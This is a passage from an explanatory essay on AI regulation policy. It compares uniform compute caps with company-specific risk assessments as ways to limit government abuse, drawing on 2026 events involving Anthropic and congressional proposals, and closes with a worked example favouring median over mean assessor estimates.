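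Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but they disagree on how to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have worked on a narrower plan, without a cap, under which companies would test their models and report catastrophic risks. Basu thought in September that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whichever party won Congress, because Trump could veto it.

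### Whether a uniform limit is harder to abuse

The AI Futures Project argues that a compute limit applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore an overrun, but investigators could compare the company's compute with the limit. If an assessor instead decides a company is too risky, nobody can prove the judgement was biased.

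Events in 2026 give some support to this. In June, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Amazon had raised concerns with the Treasury secretary, who already knew of the Mythos model because large banks planned to use it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described such decisions as passing through improvised channels. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had earlier called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs" and that his defence secretary called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". The officials may have had good safety reasons for acting in June, but outsiders had no clear rule to check the decision against.

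Even under a uniform limit, a hostile government could choose which company to audit, how to classify its research or which of its chips to count at a higher rate. It could also cut the cap soon after a favoured company finished a big run and shortly before a rival started one. The same percentage can also affect companies very differently, as the proposed minimum share for customers would hurt Z.ai. Most of these abuses would leave a record, though, and a court could ask why the regulator had treated two licensees differently. Fixed dates for changing the cap and published audit schedules would make abuse harder.

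Under uniform quotas, a careful company gets no more compute than a careless one. A regulator could keep part of the benefit of risk-based quotas by using risk assessments to set the total rather than each company's share. A bad assessment would then cut everyone's compute. This would make it hard to use an assessment for revenge against one company, but careful companies would lose compute because of a careless one.

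If a government does judge companies one by one, taking the median of several assessors' estimates would make the result harder for officials to sway than taking an average. The AI Futures Project suggests a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. Suppose five assessors count equally and the limit is a 1% risk a month. Four put a company's risk at 0.8%, and the fifth, under pressure from officials, says 6%. The average is 1.84%, so the company has to stop. The median is still 0.8%, and officials would have to sway three assessors to push it over the limit.
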